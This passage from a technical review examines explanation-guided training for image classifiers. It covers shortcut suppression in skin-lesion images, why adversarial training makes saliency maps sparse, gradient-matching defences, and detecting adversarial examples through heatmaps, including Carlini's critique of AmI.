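Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, replaced the gradient with contextual decomposition, a method that splits a class score into two parts. One part, $\beta$, comes from a chosen group of features, and the other comes from everything else. If a neuron adds 3 from a coloured patch and 2 from a skin lesion, $\beta$ for the patch is 3. The method carries both parts through the network layer by layer. The training penalty is

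$$\lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{S} \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - t_{i,S} \big\rVert_1,$$

where $S$ is a group of features in image $i$ and $t$ is the importance it should have, which is zero for a shortcut. (The researchers first convert $\beta$ to a probability scale.) Since $\beta$ measures a contribution and not a slope, it need not vanish where the score has levelled off. It also takes less memory to train with, because a gradient penalty requires the computer to calculate gradients of gradients.

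Their main test used 21,654 skin images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. About half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, and none of the cancer images did, so a network could treat a patch as a sign that the lesion was harmless. A program made the masks by dividing each image into segments and marking those whose colour differed strongly from what the researchers call typical Caucasian skin. Patches closer to skin colour seemed harder to suppress, and the colour rule would presumably need changing for patients with darker skin.

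Rieger and colleagues compared four ways of training the network. The F1 score combines the share of predicted cancers that are real with the share of real cancers the model finds, and, as with the AUC, a higher score is better.

| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, after dropping every training image with a patch | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
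| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

The contextual decomposition penalty did best, but it beat dropping the images with patches, which uses no explanation, by only 0.01 in AUC and 0.02 in F1. This is a small improvement for a more complicated training procedure, especially since both approaches need a program that can find the patches. Dropping images would do more harm in a smaller dataset, or if almost every benign image had a patch.

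The gradient penalty's poor result may be partly due to how it was trained. It needed so much memory that the researchers had to use small batches and a low learning rate, and they could not search widely for better settings. On the digits with grey squares, the gradient penalty reached 99.0% and contextual decomposition 97.2%.

The test images also leave out the most dangerous case, a cancer with a patch next to it, which a network that relied on patches might call benign. No cancer image in the collection had a patch, so the shortcut could only help performance on the full test set. Pasting patches onto cancer images, as Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the tag onto a car, would measure the danger directly. Rieger and colleagues computed Grad-CAM heatmaps after training and found less weight on the patches. This is better evidence than a low value of $\beta$, because training had not targeted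 Grad-CAM, but it is still indirect.

Contextual decomposition had a clearer advantage when the shortcut was part of the object. In another experiment, each digit had its own colour in training, and the test images had inverted colours. An ordinary network and one trained with a gradient penalty both classified only 0.2% of the test images correctly. Rieger and colleagues used contextual decomposition to penalise the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. Accuracy rose to 31%, so the network still misclassified most of the images. As they acknowledge, converting the images to a single colour channel would have solved the problem easily.

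They also planted misleading words in film reviews, such as "he" in negative reviews and "she" in positive ones. On test reviews that contained these pronouns, the penalty raised accuracy from 64% to 78%.

Deleting a feature does not always work, because other features can carry the same information. Rieger and colleagues illustrate this with the COMPAS data, though their test concerned fairness rather than shortcuts. Among people who did not reoffend, the model recommended prison for 47% of black defendants and 22% of white defendants. Hiding race from the model barely changed these rates, which became 44% and 23%. Using an explanation penalty to make the model give race more importance, so that it could account for differences between the groups, lowered the rates to 39% and 20% with no loss of accuracy, though the gap was still wide.

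### Changing the data instead

DeGrave and Janizek emphasize data over training methods. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says new network designs made little difference to their results, while collecting better data had a sizeable effect. They recommend that every hospital in a study supply images of patients both with and without the disease, and that clinicians help identify possible shortcuts before training.

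Software can do part of that checking. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents AutoQC, a free set of tools that summarises a large collection of X-rays and suggests which images a person should review. The paper warns that adding more data does not necessarily reduce shortcut learning.

Unlike heatmaps and penalties, balanced data collection can remove a shortcut that nobody has noticed. If each hospital contributes the same proportion of patients with the disease, a hospital's tag no longer predicts the diagnosis. This balancing doesn't help with cues that track illness within a single hospital. The word "portable" on a chest X-ray would still predict disease if the hospital used portable machines mainly for patients too ill to leave their beds.

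## Whether clearer heatmaps make a model harder to fool

Penalties on explanations can steer a network away from a shortcut, and several groups have also tried them as a defense against adversarial examples. The idea came from a side effect of adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues noticed that the input gradients of adversarially trained networks trace the object in a photograph, while an ordinary network's gradients look like noise. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) report in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* that Tsipras's group called this an "unexpected benefit" of robustness, since the training objective does not include heatmap clarity.

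Other defences have the same effect. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, studied randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. To see what a gradient responds to, researchers can repeatedly change an image's pixels to raise the score for a chosen class. With an ordinary network, this usually produces a grainy version of the original picture, whereas with an adversarially trained or smoothed classifier, the picture starts to look like the chosen class.

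If robustness produces clear heatmaps, training a network to have clear heatmaps might make it robust, without the computation needed to generate attacks at every training step. Whether that is plausible depends on why robustness makes heatmaps clear.

### Why adversarial training thins out the gradient

Write $L(x)$ for the network's error on an image $x$ and $g$ for the gradient of that error, with one entry per pixel value. For a small change $\delta$,

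$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta.$$

An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε does the most damage by moving pixel $i$ the full distance in the direction of the sign of $g_i$. That adds $\epsilon |g_i|$ to the error, so the worst error within the limit is

$$\max_{\delta} L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon \sum_i |g_i|.$$

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side, so to a first approximation it minimises the ordinary error plus a penalty of ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values, an average absolute gradient of 0.01 and an ε of 8/255, the penalty is 0.96.

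A penalty on the absolute values of gradient entries tends to push many of them to zero, because shrinking an entry from 0.01 to 0 lowers the penalty as much as shrinking one from 1 to 0.99. If the penalty used squares, the first change would lower it by 0.0001 and the second by 0.0199, so training would do little to remove small entries. Small entries scattered over the background make an ordinary heatmap look noisy.

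A heatmap usually shows the gradient of a class score, not of the error. With two classes and one score, the error's gradient is a multiple of the score's gradient, so both are zero at the same pixels. With more classes, the error's gradient combines the gradients of all the class scores, so it can be nonzero at pixels where the heatmap is zero.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, turned this argument into a theorem for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes. They let the number of training examples and units grow while ε shrinks to zero. In the limit, training selects a classifier that makes as few mistakes as any classifier of this type can. Among all such classifiers, it picks one with the smallest value of

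$$\int \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha\, [f]_{\mathcal{B}}.$$

The first term is the sum of absolute gradients, averaged over the data. The second measures how large the network's weights must be to produce the function $f$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the usual penalty on large weights relative to ε. For a linear model, the expression becomes the sum of the absolute weights plus $\alpha$ times their Euclidean length, which statisticians use to select a few variables out of many.

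The theorem does not cover a fixed ε of the kind used in practice, such as 8/255, and the objective it covers is identical to adversarial training only for certain measures of error. Lunk and colleagues expect the result to extend to more classes and to some deep networks, but have not proved it. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, deep networks trained with a larger ε had a smaller sum of absolute gradients and more gradient entries near zero. Even a small ε that hardly affected accuracy made the gradients sparser.

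They also tested this explanation. If the attacker's limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of to each pixel, the same derivation gives a penalty on the Euclidean length of the gradient, which does not particularly push entries to zero. Training against such attacks did not make the gradients sparser as measured by Hoyer sparsity, the additional measure they used for this check.

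Sparsity alone does not explain why the remaining gradients fall on the object. One reason is probably that adversarial training penalises large gradients. Suppose a network can tell two classes apart by the brightness of a patch, which differs by 0.5 between them, or by a faint pattern that differs by 0.01. To separate the classes by one point of score, a linear model needs a weight of 2 on the patch or 100 on the pattern. An attacker with an ε of 8/255 can then shift the score by 0.06 if the model uses the patch, or by 3.1 if it uses the pattern. Adversarial training therefore pushes the model towards the patch, which is also the cue a person can see.

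Adversarial training can make heatmaps clearer but worse in other respects. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) measured how concentrated heatmaps were with the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels matter equally and close to 1 if a few pixels have nearly all the importance. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the index from 0.49 to 0.68, and the heatmaps also withstood random noise better. But the ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the network's output rose from 2.33 to 2.55, and a higher value is worse. Part of that rise may come from a smaller denominator, because a robust network's outputs change less.

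### Distance from the decision boundary

Etmann and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They define a classifier's robustness at an image as the distance to the nearest image that it would put in a different class. For a linear classifier that reports the sign of $x \cdot z$, with weights $z$, this distance is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|x \cdot z|}{\lVert z \rVert} = \lVert x \rVert\, |\cos \theta|,$$

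where θ is the angle between the image and the weights. For the image (3, 4), weights of (1, 0) give a distance of 3. Weights of (3, 4) give a distance of 5, the largest possible, because they point in the same direction as the image. The weights are also the heatmap, so for this image the more robust classifier has the heatmap that looks more like the picture. Etmann and colleagues call this resemblance alignment.

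The relationship is weaker in a neural network, which has constant terms and a gradient that varies from place to place. Experiments to measure it used 16 networks trained on handwritten digits and a series of fine-tuned ImageNet networks, with a penalty on the input gradient that varied in strength. For each network, 1,000 images were attacked with three methods to estimate the distances. The median alignment rose with the median distance on ImageNet. On digits it also rose, but eventually levelled off. The relationship was less reliable for single images, and stronger in networks that behaved more like linear models.

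Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that alignment is only a rough stand-in for a good explanation. On a digit with a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the heatmap's values there add nothing to the product $x \cdot z$, even if the network relies on the absence of a stroke. Alignment also depends on how the image is encoded. A copy of the image would have the highest possible alignment, so a heatmap can score well without showing which parts of the image mattered.

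### Penalising the input gradient

Training for clearer gradients began before anyone had explained the side effect. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, penalised the input gradient at every pixel, whereas the penalty against shortcuts applied only to pixels that people had marked. With a penalty of strength λ, training minimises

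$$L(x) + \lambda \lVert \nabla L(x) \rVert^2.$$

*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), a thesis that includes much of the same work, argues that a network with smooth, small gradients should be harder to attack, because many attacks use the raw input gradient to decide how to change the image. Its heatmap should also be easier to read. The thesis also warns against cleaning up the heatmap alone, because an explanation method that smooths away gradients in the background may hide the model's sensitivity to the background.

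Ross and Doshi-Velez found that the penalty made gradients easier to interpret and protected networks against transferred attacks, which use adversarial examples designed on one model to fool another. When they attacked the penalised networks directly, the resulting images fooled other models equally well, and people judged the penalised networks' mistakes more reasonable than those of other networks. This suggests that the attacker had to change something a person would recognise.

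Resistance to transferred attacks is a fairly weak test, however, because the attacker has not adapted the image to the network under attack. The penalty also controls the slope only at the training images. For example, the error could be flat within 0.01 of a training image and then rise with a slope of 100. The penalty would be zero because the gradient at the image is zero, but moving 0.03 away would add 2 to the error. Multi-step adversarial training searches the area around the image and may find that rise.

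### Training a network to match a heatmap

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, separated the size of the gradient from its direction. They trained networks to minimise

$$L(x) - \lambda_d \cos\big(J(x),\, I(x)\big) + \lambda_m \lVert J(x) \rVert.$$

Here $J(x)$ is the gradient of the correct class's score and $I(x)$ is a target heatmap. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction, so the middle term rewards alignment regardless of the gradient's size. The last term keeps the gradient small. The two λ values set the strength of these two terms.

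The middle term is based on the idea that a network cannot be accurate if all its gradients are zero. The network has to respond to some pixels, and the target specifies which. The targets are SmoothGrad heatmaps from an adversarially trained network, each averaged over 50 noisy copies of an image, with values within one standard deviation of the heatmap's mean set to zero.

They also trained several networks for comparison. One used a penalty on the size of the gradients for all ten classes, with no target. Another used targets whose pixels the researchers had randomly rearranged, which keeps the same values but destroys the picture. Others used heatmaps from an ordinary network, or plain gradients from the robust network instead of SmoothGrad. All of them used the same large architecture on CIFAR-10, and a 40-step attack produced these results:

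| Training | Correct, untouched images | Correct, attacked at 4/255 | Correct, attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| Gradient penalty alone | 85.4% | 32.3% | 2.5% |
| Scrambled heatmaps | 85.7% | 29.2% | 1.9% |
| Heatmaps from a non-robust model | 84.4% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| Plain gradients from a robust model | 85.4% | 39.9% | 8.2% |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps from a robust model | 85.7% | 46.6% | 14.3% |
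| Adversarial training | 90.3% | 59.4% | 25.4% |

The only useful target heatmaps came from a network that adversarial training had already made robust. Heatmaps from an ordinary network worked no better than scrambled ones, even though SmoothGrad had brought out recognisable parts of some objects, such as a bird's head and neck. On both untouched and attacked images, the robust network (bottom row) was more accurate than the networks trained to match its heatmaps, so Noack and colleagues do not offer the method as a practical defence.

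The figures probably overstate robustness slightly in every row. The researchers ran each attack from three random starting points and averaged the results, while a stricter test would count an image as a failure if any of the three attacks succeeded. The bottom row, however, understates the benefit of adversarial training, because the researchers trained that network against changes limited by total Euclidean length but tested it against changes limited per pixel.

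In a second set of networks with stronger penalties, the heatmaps' advantage was smaller. At an attack size of 8/255, accuracy on attacked images was 11.2% with the gradient penalty alone and 18.8% with the robust model's heatmaps. Accuracy on untouched images was about 79% in both cases. An adversarially trained network reached 38.4% on attacked images and 76.0% on untouched ones.

### Small gradients or meaningful ones

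Under the weaker attack in the table (4/255), the gradient penalty alone raises accuracy from 0.7% to 32.3%, and the best heatmaps raise it to 46.6%, so small gradients account for about two thirds of the gain. Under the stronger attack (8/255), they account for less than a fifth, and the direction of the gradient matters much more. This fits the first-order argument, since the gradient at an image is a less accurate guide to the model's behavior farther from that image.

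Noack and colleagues give further evidence that gradient size does not fully explain robustness. The gradient penalty produced smaller gradients than training on target heatmaps did, but the networks were less robust. In tests on handwritten digits, they also scrambled between 10% and 100% of the pixels in the target heatmaps. With more scrambling, the gradients became smaller and the networks became easier to fool. At an ε of 0.2, networks trained on intact heatmaps classified 66.9% of attacked digits correctly, compared with 54.4% for networks trained on fully scrambled heatmaps.

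They conclude that interpretability itself helps, because the SmoothGrad targets, which look clearer, beat the robust network's plain gradients. A simpler explanation is that SmoothGrad gives the student more information about how the robust network behaves around each training image, because it averages that network's gradients over 50 nearby images. The student may have learned from that information whether or not the heatmap looks clear to a person. The researchers also chose $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_m$ to suit the robust network's plain gradients and reused them for all the other targets, which could have put the non-robust heatmaps at a disadvantage.

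The other argument is that students sometimes beat their teachers. On digits at an ε of 0.30, the network trained on SmoothGrad heatmaps reached 11.5% accuracy and the best adversarially trained network 10.9%. But giving the same answer for every image would get about 10% right, so neither result is strong evidence. At an ε of 0.25, the student reached 41.2% and its own teacher 32.1%, which is more convincing, though another adversarially trained network reached 50.0%.

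### Targets that need no robust model

A fairer test of the reverse question needs target gradients that are independent of adversarial training. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) built such targets in two ways. The simple way is to choose a representative image $r$ for each class and use the direction from the input image $x$ towards it, $r - x$. The representative can be an arbitrary image from the class, the average of all images in the class, or the image in the class most similar to $x$.

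The other way uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise step by step. Such a model can estimate which change would make a noisy image $x_t$ more typical of photographs in general, and which would make it more typical of class $y$. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two is the direction that makes class $y$ more probable:

$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x_t) = \nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) - \nabla \log p(x_t).$$

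The network then learns to classify the images and to match the direction of its gradients to the targets for every class. It never trains on an attacked image, and the loss has no term for the size of the gradients.

Ganz and colleagues tested their networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes one needing no gradients. It is harder to withstand than an ordinary multi-step attack. The results for a standard network design on CIFAR-10 were:

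| Training | Correct, untouched images | Correct, attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| Towards the most similar photograph | 80.7% | 7.5% |
| Towards the class average | 81.4% | 11.2% |
| Towards one photograph | 79.5% | 13.5% |
| Diffusion model | 78.6% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training | 82.5% | 37.6% |

A network can gain real robustness from target gradients alone, without a robust teacher or a direct penalty on gradient size. This is the best evidence that recognisable gradients can lead to robustness, as well as the reverse. Weighting the targets more heavily made the gradients more recognisable and the network more robust, although the researchers judged recognisability by eye.

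The results for the simple targets still leave it unclear whether gradients help because they are meaningful to humans. If a class score's gradient pointed exactly from every image towards one fixed picture, the score would depend only on the distance to that picture. The network would then be comparing images with templates, and could make little use of the faint pixel patterns that attacks exploit. As a target, one arbitrary photograph works about as well as a class average, even though the direction towards a random picture of a truck explains little about why something is a truck.

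The method compared better with adversarial training when data were scarce. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion targets gave 74.8% accuracy on untouched images and 43.5% under attack at 4/255, while adversarial training gave 54.9% and 28.3%. With a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the diffusion targets gave much higher accuracy on untouched images (85.8% versus 62.2%) but slightly lower accuracy under attack (22.1% versus 24.6%). On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they also gave lower accuracy under attack than adversarial training (8.2% versus 14.6%).

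Ganz and colleagues also added the targets to existing defences. The accuracy of TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, rose from 43.5% to 45.8% under attack and from 83.0% to 84.6% on untouched images. Defences usually lose accuracy on untouched images when they gain robustness, so even a small improvement in both is valuable.

### Explanation-guided defences from 2026

More recent defences usually combine explanations with some adversarial training, which makes it harder to tell which part does the work. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* proposes a method called EGAT. Its loss has four parts:

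$$L_{\text{class}} + 0.5\, L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{guide}} + L_{\text{mix}}.$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary error. $L_{\text{adv}}$ penalises differences between the network's outputs for an image and an attacked copy, and between their Grad-CAM heatmaps. $L_{\text{guide}}$ pulls the heatmap towards a guide map that marks the regions the network should use, and $L_{\text{mix}}$ trains the network on blends of two images from the same class.

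The guide map is a greyscale copy of the photograph, so people don't have to mark each image. But the map gives brighter areas more weight, which means a white wall counts for more than a black dog standing in front of it.

The researchers tested EGAT on VLCS, about 25,000 photographs from four sources, and on Terra Incognita, about 11,000 wildlife pictures from cameras at four locations. They report a 37% improvement in accuracy under attack, with 16% more training time. They don't name the baseline for the 37%, but the figure matches the gap on VLCS, where EGAT classified an average of 62.8% of attacked images correctly across the four sources and the best competing method classified 25.9%. If this is the comparison they meant, the improvement is 37 percentage points, which is larger than a 37% relative gain.

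Most of the competing methods were not designed to withstand attacks, and the main comparison doesn't include ordinary multi-step adversarial training. The paper's ablation, which removes one part of the loss at a time, is more informative. Removing the guide term raised average accuracy under attack from 62.8% to 64.0% on VLCS and from 50.1% to 52.3% on Terra Incognita. Removing only the adversarial term lowered accuracy on Terra Incognita to 21.5%, compared with 10.5% for standard training. Nearly all of the robustness therefore came from the adversarial term. That term includes the penalty on heatmap changes, which may have helped, but the researchers did not remove it separately.

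The guide term did not consistently improve the explanations either. Comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's output after removing the highlighted regions, rose from an average of 55 to 66 on Terra Incognita but fell from 19 to 18 on VLCS.

Better guide maps may instead improve accuracy on untouched photographs from an unfamiliar source. When the researchers replaced the greyscale copies with maps that people had labelled, this accuracy rose from 46.6% to 56.8% in one test and from 39.0% to 45.4% in another. They did not report how those networks performed under attack.

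In *Explainability-Guided Defense*, Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026) use LIME to look for features that a network should not rely on. They flag a feature if LIME gives it a lot of weight but a separate reference network does not support it, if its gradient is unusually large, or if its LIME weight varies a lot when the input changes slightly. They then hide the flagged features, penalise their gradients and train on single-step adversarial examples. After retraining, they run LIME again and repeat the cycle.

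The refined network classified 71.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a multi-step attack with an ε of 0.01 (less than a third of 8/255), compared with 44.1% for the original network. Under a single-step attack with an ε of 0.03, the figures were 50.1% and 22.0%. The refinement includes adversarial training, which might have produced the gain without LIME. A comparison with a network given only the same adversarial training would have settled this, but the researchers compared the refined network only with the original.

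Some results also suggest that the attacks were weak. The standard network of Noack and colleagues classified under 1% of images correctly at 4/255, so 44% for an undefended network at 0.01 looks high. Both of Wang and colleagues' networks also did better on attacked images that already had random noise than on attacked images that had been clean. For example, the original network classified 65.9% of images with Gaussian noise correctly under the same multi-step attack. Noise should make classification harder, so the two tests probably differed in some other way.

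Their theoretical guarantee also has a gap. It gives a minimum size for a successful attack, but leaves out the flagged features because their gradients are now small. Small gradients can add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed for linear models. If 2,000 flagged values each have a gradient of 0.01, an attacker with an ε of 8/255 can still move the score by 0.63 by changing only those values.

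Bhusal and colleagues aim to improve the explanations of a network that is already adversarially trained. They add a block near the start of the network that blurs each feature map, recombines the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals:

$$A + \text{Conv}_{1 \times 1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big),$$

where $A$ is the set of feature maps and $G_\sigma$ is a Gaussian blur. Blurring removes abrupt changes between neighbouring positions, which would otherwise make the gradient jump.

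Sixty-five graduate students who had worked in computer vision rated from 1 to 5 whether a heatmap gave enough information to understand the network's decision. The average was 2.08 for ordinary networks, 2.99 for adversarially trained ones and 3.33 with the added blur. When they saw all three heatmaps side by side, 58% chose the one from the network with blur as the easiest to understand.

Robustness hardly moved. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 54.3% without the blur and 53.9% with it. On small pictures of clothes it went from 67.7% to 66.8%, and on Imagenette from 12.2% to 13.5%, where accuracy on untouched images fell by four points. Here the heatmaps became clearer to people while the network remained about as easy to fool, so clarity on its own does not bring robustness. (The CIFAR-10 figures are not comparable with those above, because the researchers trained with an ε of 0.1,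 about three times 8/255. If they also attacked with that limit, 54% would be surprisingly high.)

### Strong attacks and the best current defences

A defence that works by changing gradients needs particularly strict testing. Most attacks follow the gradient, so if training leaves the network with flat or erratic gradients, they can fail even though adversarial examples exist nearby. The capped loan score, with its zero gradient, is an extreme case. Adaptive attacks avoid this problem by tailoring the method to the defence, for example by using a smoother version of the network or a search that needs no gradients.

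| Defence | Compared with | Attacks in the test | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGAT's guide term | The same training without it | Multi-step | 64.0% → 62.8% (VLCS) |
| LIME-guided refinement | The unrefined network | Single-step and multi-step | 44.1% → 71.4% (CIFAR-10, ε of 0.01) |
| Feature-map smoothing | Adversarial training | Multi-step | 54.3% → 53.9% (CIFAR-10) |

None of the three 2026 papers reports results against AutoAttack or an attack designed for its own defence. EGAT had the broadest testing. Besides the standard single-step and multi-step attacks, it was tested against one that uses momentum to make getting stuck less likely and one that uses a diffusion model to make more natural-looking changes. EGAT did best or nearly best against all of them, but its accuracy on Terra Incognita fell to about 10% to 20% under the larger multi-step attacks. The missing tests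 matter most for the LIME-guided refinement, which claims a large gain and penalises gradients directly. They matter less for feature-map smoothing, because that paper claims only to preserve robustness and its multi-step attack takes the blur into account.

Ganz and colleagues used AutoAttack, so their figures are the easiest to compare with the best defences. Their most robust CIFAR-10 network classifies 45.8% of images correctly under attacks of size 8/255, compared with 75.28% for the leading model on RobustBench. Much of that difference probably comes from the leading models' larger networks and additional training data. A direct test would be to add target gradients to one of those models and measure whether the two-point gain that Ganz and colleagues saw with TRADES still appears.

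## Recognising an attacked input by its explanation

Even the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench misclassifies about a quarter of the images attacked at 8/255. A system that can't classify an attacked image correctly might still detect the attack and pass the image to a person. Explanations seem well suited to detecting attacks. An adversarial example looks almost the same as the original, but the network classifies it differently, presumably because it responds to something other than the features a person would point to. The explanation may therefore look abnormal even though the image looks normal.

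### A detector for altered faces

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) used this idea to build a detector called AmI. It detects attacks on VGG-Face, a network that names the person in a photograph. They assumed that the network recognises a genuine photograph mainly by the eyes, nose and mouth, and that an attack works through neurons that don't represent these features.

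To find the neurons that respond to noses, the researchers replaced the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and noted which neurons changed most. They then pasted the original nose onto other faces and noted which neurons changed least. Only neurons on both lists counted as nose neurons. Ten photographs were enough. The layers have between 64 and 4,096 neurons each, and fewer than 20 in any layer qualified for any one feature.

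AmI runs the original network alongside a version that amplifies the face neurons and dampens the rest. If the two versions predict different identities, AmI flags the photograph.

Tao and colleagues made 100 altered photographs for each attack they tested. AmI flagged 94% of them on average across seven kinds of attack and wrongly flagged 9.91% of untouched photographs. Feature squeezing, a detector that checks whether simplifying the colours and smoothing the image changes the answer, flagged 55% of the altered photographs and 23.32% of the untouched ones.

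Some of the detailed results suggest that AmI may have succeeded by detecting images near the network's boundary between two people, whether or not the network had ignored the person's face. AmI scored 99% against an attack that keeps the total change to the image as small as possible. Such an attack usually stops soon after the label flips, which leaves the image close to that boundary. Almost any disturbance to the network could then flip the label back.

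### Carlini's re-evaluation

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) has a one-word abstract, "No." Carlini reduced AmI's detection rate to 0% for attacks that succeed if the network names any wrong person, even though the detector flagged some untouched photographs. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.01, about a third of the usual limit.

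Carlini made the altered images with the original network alone, without designing them to evade AmI. He then checked whether AmI detected them, and tried again if it did. The median number of attempts was 25. Carlini expected an attack designed against AmI to be much more efficient.

The rates of 94% and 0% are less contradictory than they look, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one image to get through. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean that AmI caught about 97% of them. The 0% does not cover attackers who must pass as one particular person, which is harder.

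Carlini concludes that people who propose a defence should find out why the attacks failed before crediting the defence. An attack can fail because the researchers applied it badly or chose a weak one. The original paper also didn't specify what the attacker could know or how much they could change the image, so nobody could check its security claim precisely.

When Ma and Ye (2025) reran AmI in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, they also found that its detection rate depended on β, a setting that controls how strongly AmI amplifies the face neurons. At the default β of 60, AmI caught between 19% and 66% of the altered photographs, depending on the attack, whereas Tao and colleagues had reported 85% to 98% for the same attacks. Ma and Ye matched the reported figures by choosing β to suit each attack, with values from 8 to 19, but a defender doesn't know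 in advance which attack is coming.

Ma and Ye also repeated Carlini's kind of attack. AmI missed three altered images at the default setting, but caught all three when β was lowered to 5. Ma and Ye describe this as a 100% detection rate, but it is weak evidence that AmI can recognise attacks, because at that setting it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images (92%) that the network still identified correctly.

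### Why a new label has to change a heatmap

AmI's failure doesn't rule out recognising attacked inputs by their explanations. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* that a successful attack must change the heatmaps if their values add up to the class score.

Write $I(x, c)$ for the heatmap of image $x$ for class $c$, and $f_c(x)$ for the class score. An attack turns $x$ into $x'$ and the label from $y$ into $y'$. The researchers measure the average change in two heatmaps, one for the old class and one for the new:

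$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert I(x, y) - I(x', y)\rVert_1 + \lVert I(x, y') - I(x', y')\rVert_1\Big),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of all the entries. The bound is

$$D \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x)\big),$$

or half the margin by which the old class originally led the new one.

The proof relies on the fact that a total cannot change by more than the sum of the changes in its parts. The heatmap for the old class must therefore change by at least $f_y(x) - f_y(x')$, the fall in that class's score. The heatmap for the new class must change by at least $f_{y'}(x') - f_{y'}(x)$, the rise in its score. Adding the two and rearranging gives

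$$2D \;\ge\; \big[f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x)\big] + \big[f_{y'}(x') - f_y(x')\big].$$

The second bracket cannot be negative, because the new class scores at least as high as the old one after a successful attack. Dropping it and halving both sides gives the bound.

Suppose the old class starts with a score of 6 and the new class with 2. The margin is 4, so the two heatmaps must change by at least 2 on average. An attacker can reach that point in different ways:

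| Scores after the attack (old, new) | Least change, old class | Least change, new class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 and 6.1 | 0 | 4.1 | 2.05 |
| 1.9 and 2 | 4.1 | 0 | 2.05 |

The condition on the heatmaps holds for CAM, the simpler method that Grad-CAM extends. The bound also applies to integrated gradients, because the baseline's score cancels in the comparison, but not to the plain gradient, whose entries don't sum to any particular quantity.

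The bound does not contain ε, the limit on pixel changes, so an attacker who is allowed larger changes still can't get below it. The bound was also fairly tight on a small CIFAR-10 network, where the median change in the heatmaps was 4.36 and the median bound was 3.54.

The bound guarantees less than it seems to. If the network was already unsure, with scores of 3.1 and 3.0, the heatmaps need to change by only 0.05. The bound also applies only to the size of the change, not its pattern. Suppose the old class's heatmap has two pixels worth 4 and 2, and the new class's has two worth 1 each. An attack could shrink the first heatmap by a third and double the second. The scores would then be tied at 4, and the average change would be exactly 2. Most tools rescale a heatmap before displaying it, so a viewer would see no difference. A detector that compared the raw totals would detect the change,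 but those totals are the class scores, which it could read without computing a heatmap.

### Checking one class, and checking without the original

The table also shows that checking only one class can miss an attack. In the second row, the attacker leaves the old class's score at 6 and raises the new class's to 6.1, so the heatmap for the old class need not change. In the third row, the heatmap for the new class need not change.

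Boopathy and colleagues believe this explains why two earlier groups found that fooling a classifier while keeping its heatmap nearly intact was not much harder than fooling the classifier alone. Both groups had compared heatmaps for only one class. Boopathy's team repeated such attacks, looking for images that changed the label and disturbed the heatmaps as little as possible. When they compared heatmaps for both the original and the new class, the disturbance stayed large even as they allowed bigger changes to the pixels. Averaging over every class made the attack easier to hide, probably because most classes have little to do with any particular attack.

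A more basic difficulty is that the bound compares the attacked image's heatmaps with those of the original, and a detector in use doesn't have the original. A face-recognition system at a door, for example, receives only one picture, so it has no other heatmaps to compare with that picture's, and an unusual heatmap might come from an attack or from an unusual face.

### Turning the bound into a training penalty

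The developer has the original images during training, so Boopathy and colleagues used the bound there. If every allowed change to an image alters the two heatmaps by less than half the margin, none of those changes can alter the label. Their method therefore trains the network to keep its heatmaps steady under attack. Unlike the methods that train a network to match target heatmaps, it doesn't specify what the heatmaps should look like.

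The developer doesn't know which wrong class an attacker will choose. The penalty therefore includes all of them, weighted by the probability $p_i(x')$ that the network assigns to each class on the altered image:

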